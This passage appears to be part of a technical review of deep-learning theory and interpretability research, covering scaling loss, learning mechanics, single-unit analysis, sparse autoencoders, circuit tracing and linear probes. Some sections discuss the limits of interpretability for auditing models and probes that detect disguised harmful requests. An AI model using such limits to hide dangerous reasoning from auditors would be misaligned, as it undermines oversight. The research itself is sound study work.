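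Some of the change could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, mentions concerns about a change in how the models split text into tokens and about the small test sample. It is sceptical of a suggestion that the graph's shape is an artefact. Anthropic's curve, published in December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

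Two broad indices of what models can do, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch, show no matching break. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suspect models also differ in how well they use the text they write before answering, which the loss of a base model doesn't measure. The loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable while hardly changing the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

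### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. They point to five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks and kernel machines.
- Infinite width and other limits make large networks easier to analyse.
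- Simple laws describe quantities such as the loss and the sharpness.
- Theorists can separate the effects of individual hyperparameters, as µP does for width.
- Different networks trained in different ways show common behaviour, including similar internal representations.

The argument from limits rests on what the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a better answer. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they could get in no other way. Much of the theory of large networks depends on this hypothesis, which has not been made precise.

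Simon and colleagues deliberately limit learning mechanics to averages and other aggregate quantities. They expect most individual measurements to obey no simple law, and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the country it shows. They leave the mechanisms inside particular networks to mechanistic interpretability. They hope learning mechanics will be the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology. A theory of training might explain how a mechanism forms, and interpretability researchers might discover new mechanisms for theorists to explain.

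The paper also responds to several objections. Some sceptics say that theorists have tried for decades and failed, but the paper argues that deep learning's success is recent and that the effort so far has been small compared with other sciences. It accepts that no theory is close to explaining large language models as a whole, but expects partial theories of their behaviour at different scales. Others argue that a theory of data is the real need, which the paper considers complementary to a theory of deep learning. To the objection that AI is about to take over research, it responds that this would be an argument against every human pursuit, and that people will still need theory to oversee the AI. This last objection has become stronger since April, as OpenAI now reports meaningful contributions from AI to the design of its most recent models.

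Lawrence Chan, who was not persuaded by the paper, writes in *Quick Paper Review* that it makes a better case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. Chan thinks the field has mostly explained regularities that experimenters had already found. Chan considers µP the main exception, but thinks developers could have found its rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. The engineers Chan has spoken to say that academic theories of this kind have not helped them train large language models.

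Chan's more basic complaint is that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough. It offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Even if the theory met all its own goals, it would fall short of the paper's title.

The complaint about ambition seems right for most of the results in this section. The mathematics of deep linear networks and neural collapse does not determine how the predicted structure is divided among the units, so better measurements of the same aggregate quantities would not reveal it. The complaint about usefulness is harder to assess. The test of µP on a 6.7-billion-parameter model was a practical success, whether or not a simpler argument could have led to the same rules. Kamb and Ganguli's work also shows that a theory can predict a great deal about a particular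 network's outputs, though only for an architecture that restricts what the network can do.

A commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain large language models, the explanation may lie in the data. Patel and Han (2026) offer some support for this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were small, and they judged the models by ten fairly easy tests. Chan replied that the learning procedure must matter too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data.

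## What do individual units respond to, and what do they do?

Some units in trained networks respond to things people can name, such as faces, beds or snow, and removing a few of them can destroy one ability. Many others respond to mixtures that nobody can describe in a phrase.

Even a unit that seems easy to describe needs more than one test, because it can pass one and fail another. The first test is whether its activation correlates with a concept, for example whether it is high when an image contains snow. The second is whether the unit causes a behaviour, for example whether switching it off stops the network from recognising ski resorts. The third is whether a written description such as "snow" predicts the unit's activation on new images.

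### Finding the inputs that activate a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used this method on a network with about a billion weights. They trained it only to reconstruct unlabeled frames from ten million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines.

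The researchers then used each unit as a face detector, classifying an image as a face whenever the unit's activation exceeded a threshold. The best unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly. Labeling every image "no face" would have been correct for 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached 74%. When the researchers retrained the network without images that contained detectable faces, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Other units in the original network detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy and human bodies with 76.7%.

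Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images makes these figures somewhat optimistic. They also show only that the unit's activation was positively correlated with the presence of a face, not what the rest of the network did with that activation.

A second method, activation maximisation, creates an input instead of searching for one. It uses gradients as training does, but changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone. If $f(x)$ is the unit's activation, the goal is

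$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=1} f(x)$$

The unit-norm input that most activates a linear unit with weights $w$ is $w/\|w\|$. A classifier that subtracts a heartbeat from a brain signal has weights $(1,-1)$, so this input is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which includes a strong reading on the sensor that carries no brain signal. An image synthesised to activate a unit can similarly include features that the unit uses only to cancel noise.

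The image that Le and colleagues synthesised for their best unit looked like a face, but whether such images are recognisable depends partly on the constraints used to generate them. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that a program by the computer scientist Jason Yosinski produced recognisable pictures only when it had to match the statistics of natural photographs. Without that constraint, it found images that looked like static and activated the unit just as strongly. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, patterns that look meaningless to people can draw the same response from networks trained on different datasets, so they are not just quirks of one network.

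### Do random directions look just as meaningful?

Each unit is one axis of the space that contains a layer's activation vectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether these axes are special. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations for image $x$, and $v$ is a direction, they looked for the images that give the largest values of

$$\phi(x)\cdot v$$

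Researchers searched for the images whose unit activations had the largest dot product with a vector $v$. When $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the search finds the images that activate one unit most. They also tried random directions, which mix all the units. On both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, one unit picked out digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual units.

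They judged the images by eye, without a numerical score, and almost any direction might pass this test because similar images tend to have similar activations. Suppose the activations for the ten digits form ten tight clusters. Along nearly every direction, one cluster will be further out than the rest, so the top ten images will all show the same digit. An observer would think they had found a detector for that digit, even if the network didn't use the direction.

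### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit matched a concept instead of judging the match by eye. They assembled images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested each unit against 1,197 of these concepts.

A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a map. Network dissection marks the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% and compares the marked region $M$ with the region $L$ that people labelled with a concept:

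$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by a unit's marked region and a concept, divided by the area covered by either, with both areas totaled over the dataset. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But the marked region is so small that high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers 5% of the total area, a unit that marks 0.5% can't score above 0.1, even if every position it marks is correct.

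The researchers checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, people could interpret 194 of 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. A unit that responds to a concept missing from the list of labels will get a poor score, even if its role is clear.

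Bau and colleagues then tested whether the axes are special by rotating them. They multiplied the layer's 256 activations by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new axis mixed all the units. The next layer can undo the rotation by multiplying by $Q^\top$, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80% after the full rotation, and by less after partial rotations.

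### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers reach conflicting conclusions from compatible observations. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images with the highest activations, while Bau and colleagues measured all the high activations in a large dataset. The ten images that most activate a random direction can be similar even if the images ranked below them have little in common. Such a direction would look meaningful in the first test but match no concept in the second.

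The evidence from network dissection is stronger because the method uses a score and compares rotated and unrotated versions of the same layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds that, for most concepts, the best single unit matched the concept better than the best axis of a rotated layer did. Szegedy and colleagues were still right that coherent top images are poor evidence that a unit is special. They were also right that the network's information does not depend on the axes, since the rotated layer supports the same accuracy.

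Training can treat the axes differently from other directions because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. In a deep linear network, we can mix the hidden units freely. How closely units align with concepts also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors, with slightly lower accuracy.

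### Units that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an early example from a late layer of an image network. Activation maximisation on one unit produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. For units like this, it often produced the same hybrid regardless of the starting image.

It can be hard to tell whether the things a unit responds to are unrelated. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Horses and dogs are four-legged animals, and a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, so each unit may detect one general property. Dogs and bathtubs have no such property in common, though they would be related if the training set included many photographs of dogs in baths.

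Polysemantic units are easy to mislabel. If a unit's activation is about 10 for dogs and 6 for bathtubs, and the dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs, the 100 images that activate it most will all show dogs, and an observer will call it a dog unit. The unit's activation does correlate with dogs, but the label does not predict its response to a bathtub. Network dissection can make a similar mistake because it keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit. One explanation for polysemantic units, given in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), is that networks spread each feature over several units and may store more features than they have units.

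### Removing a unit and measuring the damage

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers can ablate it, which means fixing its activation at a constant value, usually zero, and measuring how much performance falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method to test whether the units that are easiest to interpret matter most. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

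$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1.

Selective units mattered no more than others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was $-0.428$, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for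 classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

In the same experiments, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various settings, robustness to removal had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Someone could use this whole-network measure to choose between networks without knowing what any unit detects.

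Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* why overall accuracy hides the importance of selective units. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Selectivity predicted the damage to a unit's worst-affected class well but overall damage poorly, so both papers' measurements are right.

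Zhou and colleagues repeated the rotation test with ablation. Removing a random direction usually damaged the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, so the unit axes are special for the network's behavior as well as for the concepts people can name. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would damage most, using only the unit's scores on labelled concepts. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time. It was wrong for most units but far better than guessing among 365 classes, so correlation with a concept is useful but imperfect evidence about a unit's causal role.

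Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, because some classes will do badly by chance. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. The paper studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another place-recognition network. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

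| Units removed | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Recognising ski resorts depends mostly on 20 units, and the pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second.

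### When ablation misleads

If two units carry the same information and the next layer needs only one of them, the network loses the ability that depends on that information only when both are removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such redundancy may explain some conflicting results. In one earlier study, removing single units suggested that selectivity doesn't help, but removing many units together suggested that it does. Ablation can also overstate what a unit represents, because removing a unit that only cancels noise, like the heartbeat sensor, also does damage. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

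Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because the trained network already relies on the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that raised or lowered class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks with less selectivity coped better with natural corruptions of images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that networks with more selectivity were more robust to adversarial attacks, and that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

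In the same 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. When they removed 20 units associated with trees, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the buildings behind them. Activating 20 door units could turn a window into a door, but it produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The effect of these units depends on the activity around them, so it is incomplete to describe them only as drawing doors.

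### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's units

Language models have hundreds of thousands of units or more, so labelling them by hand is impractical. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 text excerpts marked with a unit's activations and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token, and they scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

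OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 units in the main layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. About 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the unit responded to them.

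Even the best scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Units activated 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted their explanation, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted it. One unit, explained as responding to days of the week, activated for Wednesday in one sentence but not for Thursday in another.

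The original score can miss such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score.

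Huang and colleagues' test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. If a unit responds strongly to one thing and faintly to many others, its explanation will score badly, even though it could still be a fair account of the strong responses. The explanations are also often too vague to test precisely, and more than 30% of them include the phrase "related to".

The researchers also tested whether the explanations identify units that affect the model's answers. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a group of units represents the year, replacing their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, choosing units by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing units whose activations correlated with the concept in the test sentences worked much better, but it still took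 hundreds of units. The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer.

Information about a concept is also spread across many units. Huang and colleagues trained a linear readout to recognise concepts from 16 units at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readout scored 0.73 using units whose explanations matched the concept and 0.69 using random units from the same layer.

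### Single units in newer language models

Later work has improved the automatic descriptions. In 2024, for example, Choi and colleagues described the units of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. Their system wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each unit and kept the one that best helped a specially trained model predict the unit's activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys this research, which it traces from network dissection through the GPT-2 study.

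Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same model to challenge the belief that single units are the wrong parts to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One task was to choose the right verb after a phrase, such as "are" after "The parents" or "is" after "The parent".

The model has about 459,000 of these units, too many to remove one at a time. The researchers instead estimated each unit's effect from the change in its activation between the two phrases, $\Delta v$, multiplied by a gradient:

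$$\text{estimated effect} = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To get a more reliable gradient, they held the nonlinear parts of the calculation fixed at their current values. They kept the units with the largest estimated effects and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The circuit's faithfulness is then

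$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result of replacing every unit. If the full model favours the right verb by 5, the circuit by 4.8 and a model with no working units by 1, the faithfulness is $3.8/4 = 0.95$.

About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Circuits built from the directions that sparse autoencoders find were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made single units look worse partly because they used values taken after the next weight matrix had mixed the units together. Circuits built from those values were about 100 times larger. This fits the rotation result in image networks, since the nonlinearity acts on the activations before they are mixed.

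Arora and colleagues also asked a version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 units had large estimated effects. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of each group changed the model's top answer in five of six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capital of a different state.

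One unit, automatically described as activating on the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions by rescaling this unit's activation to between zero and twice its normal value.

Huang and colleagues found no single unit with such an effect, but they studied an older model and chose units by their descriptions. Arora and colleagues chose units by their estimated effect and read the descriptions afterwards. These results suggest that descriptions are a poor way to find the units that matter, though they can help people understand those units once an intervention has identified them.

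One description of a unit may not be enough. For the capital unit, the phrase about the word "is" describes when the unit activates but omits that it helps the model name a capital instead of a state. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, therefore uses a language model to write two descriptions of each unit, one of the preceding text that activates it and one of the continuations it makes more likely.

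Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The clear story about Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from 23 hand-picked units, but the other 234 also had large estimated effects. The circuits include only units of this kind, so they also leave out how the attention layers move information between words.

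## Are there better parts to study than units?

If a network represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several of them. Many researchers therefore study directions in activation space, each of which can combine many units, and have built tools to find the directions that correspond to features. These tools have led to some convincing explanations of what language models do. But two runs of the same tool can give different directions, and nobody has a definition of a feature that would settle which are right.

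### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\, W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. A feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

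When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how often the features are active. If they are nearly always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and discards the rest. If each is 0 on 80% of inputs, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

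Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. Suppose that each direction has length 1, that $b = 0$, and that one feature has the value 1 while the others are 0. Before the nonlinearity, the network's estimate of each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the active one:

$$1, \quad \cos 72° \approx 0.31, \quad \cos 144° \approx -0.81, \quad -0.81, \quad 0.31$$

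The model recovers the active feature correctly. The other four numbers are interference. The rectified linear function sets the two negative ones to zero, so the only errors left are the two readings of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those too. If features were always exactly 0 or 1, directions of length 1.20 and a bias of $-0.45$ would recover any single active feature perfectly. But in the toy model, a bias that large would also erase weak activations, so training produces a smaller one.

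Two active features can cause much larger errors. If they are not neighbours, the network's estimate for each falls to 0.19, while its estimate for the inactive feature between them rises to 0.62. The network would then miss both features that are present and detect one that is absent. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

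We can compare the two ways of storing the features by calculating the average squared error, for features that are 0 or 1 and equally important:

| How the two dimensions are used | Each feature active 5% of the time | Each feature active 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two features stored separately, the average guessed for the other three | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| All five stored as a pentagon, with no bias | 0.06 | 1.18 |

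Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse and the model has a nonlinearity. In a linear version of the model, negative interference does as much harm as positive, and Elhage and colleagues explain that the best solution never stores more features than there are dimensions.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, every pair of 20,000 randomly chosen directions will very probably have a cosine between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

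In the pentagon, each of the two hidden numbers helps store at least four of the five features. Examined alone, either number would appear to respond to several unrelated things, as polysemantic units do. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. They say it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks, and that the neat geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy model.

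### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

The researchers chose the features in the toy model, but in a language model they can record only the activations and have to infer the features from them. Sparsity can make this possible, because a long list of mostly zeros can often be recovered from a shorter list of numbers computed from it.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that attempts the recovery. If $x$ is now a vector of activations from the language model, the autoencoder computes

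$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The vector $z$ gives the strength of each dictionary entry for one input. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries. Researchers usually call the entries features, which assumes they correspond to something the language model represents.

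The dictionary is much larger than the activation vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 entries for a layer with 2,304 activations, and set the number of entries active at a time to between 80 and 320. Early dictionaries for small transformers had entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers have since trained dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4.

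A larger constant $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but loses more of the original activations. Suppose an activation vector consists of one dictionary direction of length 1, with strength $a$. The autoencoder then chooses the entry $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes 0. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage with an approach called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest entries.

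Rewarding short lists can also distort what the entries mean. Suppose one entry represents words starting with L and another represents the word "lion". The autoencoder can use one fewer active entry for "lion" by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" entry and leaving the general entry off. The general entry then responds to most words starting with L but not to "lion", an effect called feature absorption.

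### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

A dictionary describes the activations at one point in a network. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features at one layer produce features at the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied these connections with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one.

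The researchers can then replace the units in the language model with transcoder features. The substitute is far from exact. For an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts, which excluded the easy ones and those the original got wrong. To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make up the difference, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The substitute then gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

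$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between the two features. The network of these effects is called an attribution graph. Removing its least influential parts reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

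*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. These and the Texas features then activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

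The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with capitals of other states. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

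This is good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step that represents the state. It is weaker evidence that dictionary features are the right parts to study, because Arora and colleagues later used ordinary units to find a similar sequence in a Llama model (see the previous section).

The method also revealed mechanisms that were harder to predict. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

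Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between words but not why attention moved it. They warn that someone using the method to audit a model for dangerous reasoning would quite likely miss it.

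### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If a dictionary reveals what a network has learned, a dictionary for an untrained network should look much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. A separate language model then explained each sampled entry, and they scored each explanation by how well it identified the words that activated the entry.

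The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed in random noise instead of a consistent vector for each word, and the scores fell to about chance. The explanations therefore reflected real structure, but much of it could come from the text instead of training.

A random network can pass this test because it still responds consistently to its input. An entry that is active only on the word "Tuesday" has a simple and accurate explanation, but a random network can give that word its own direction without having learned anything about weekdays. Text may already have a sparse structure that random weights largely preserve.

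Heap and colleagues also found that entries in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features, while entries in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. The interpretability scores don't capture this difference. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that an entry reflects something learned, but dictionaries for trained networks may still contain more than those for random ones.

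Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time, using some much more often than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder, with dictionaries of exactly the right size, each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequently used, while the TopK version recovered 43%. With so many directions in so few dimensions, different combinations can come close to the same vector, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

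When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200. Sparse autoencoders can therefore work extremely well under the right conditions, but nobody knows whether those conditions hold for a real language model.

The researchers also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping parts of them random. These restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as normal ones:

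| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Normal dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary dictionaries may train in something like the lazy regime, where small adjustments to random directions greatly reduce the error. But even under the 0.8 limit, a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6. The restricted dictionaries could therefore have learned a lot, so the close scores are stronger evidence against the tests than against the dictionaries.

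### When a simple probe does better

A more practical test is whether dictionaries help people do something they could not do without them. Researchers usually compare dictionaries with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples but no dictionary.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks. They expected dictionaries to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

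In most of the experiments, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and tested whether adding dictionary-based probes to the standard methods improved results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected a dictionary-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes slightly lowered overall performance. The probes gave no consistent gain in the four difficult settings either. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the work, reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

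In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result when they tried to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples, while one using about 20 could fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new tricks. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half of that gap.

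The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. These probes did worse than ones trained on the original activations, so the dictionary seemed to have discarded some information about harmful intent. After this and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such tests do not measure whether a dictionary is a good decomposition. Even with a perfect list of the model's features, a classifier restricted to a few understandable concepts could generalise worse than one that uses everything. Marks also argued that a linear probe used only to sort inputs should not count as interpretability. It can detect harmful intent without anyone learning what the model represents, and the earlier heartbeat sensor example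 shows how misleading the probe's weights could be.

This objection seems right about what the tests can prove. It is weaker against the practical complaint that a method meant to find the model's own concepts should be able to find one as important as harmful intent. Smith and colleagues allow that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model. If so, the dictionary could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts.

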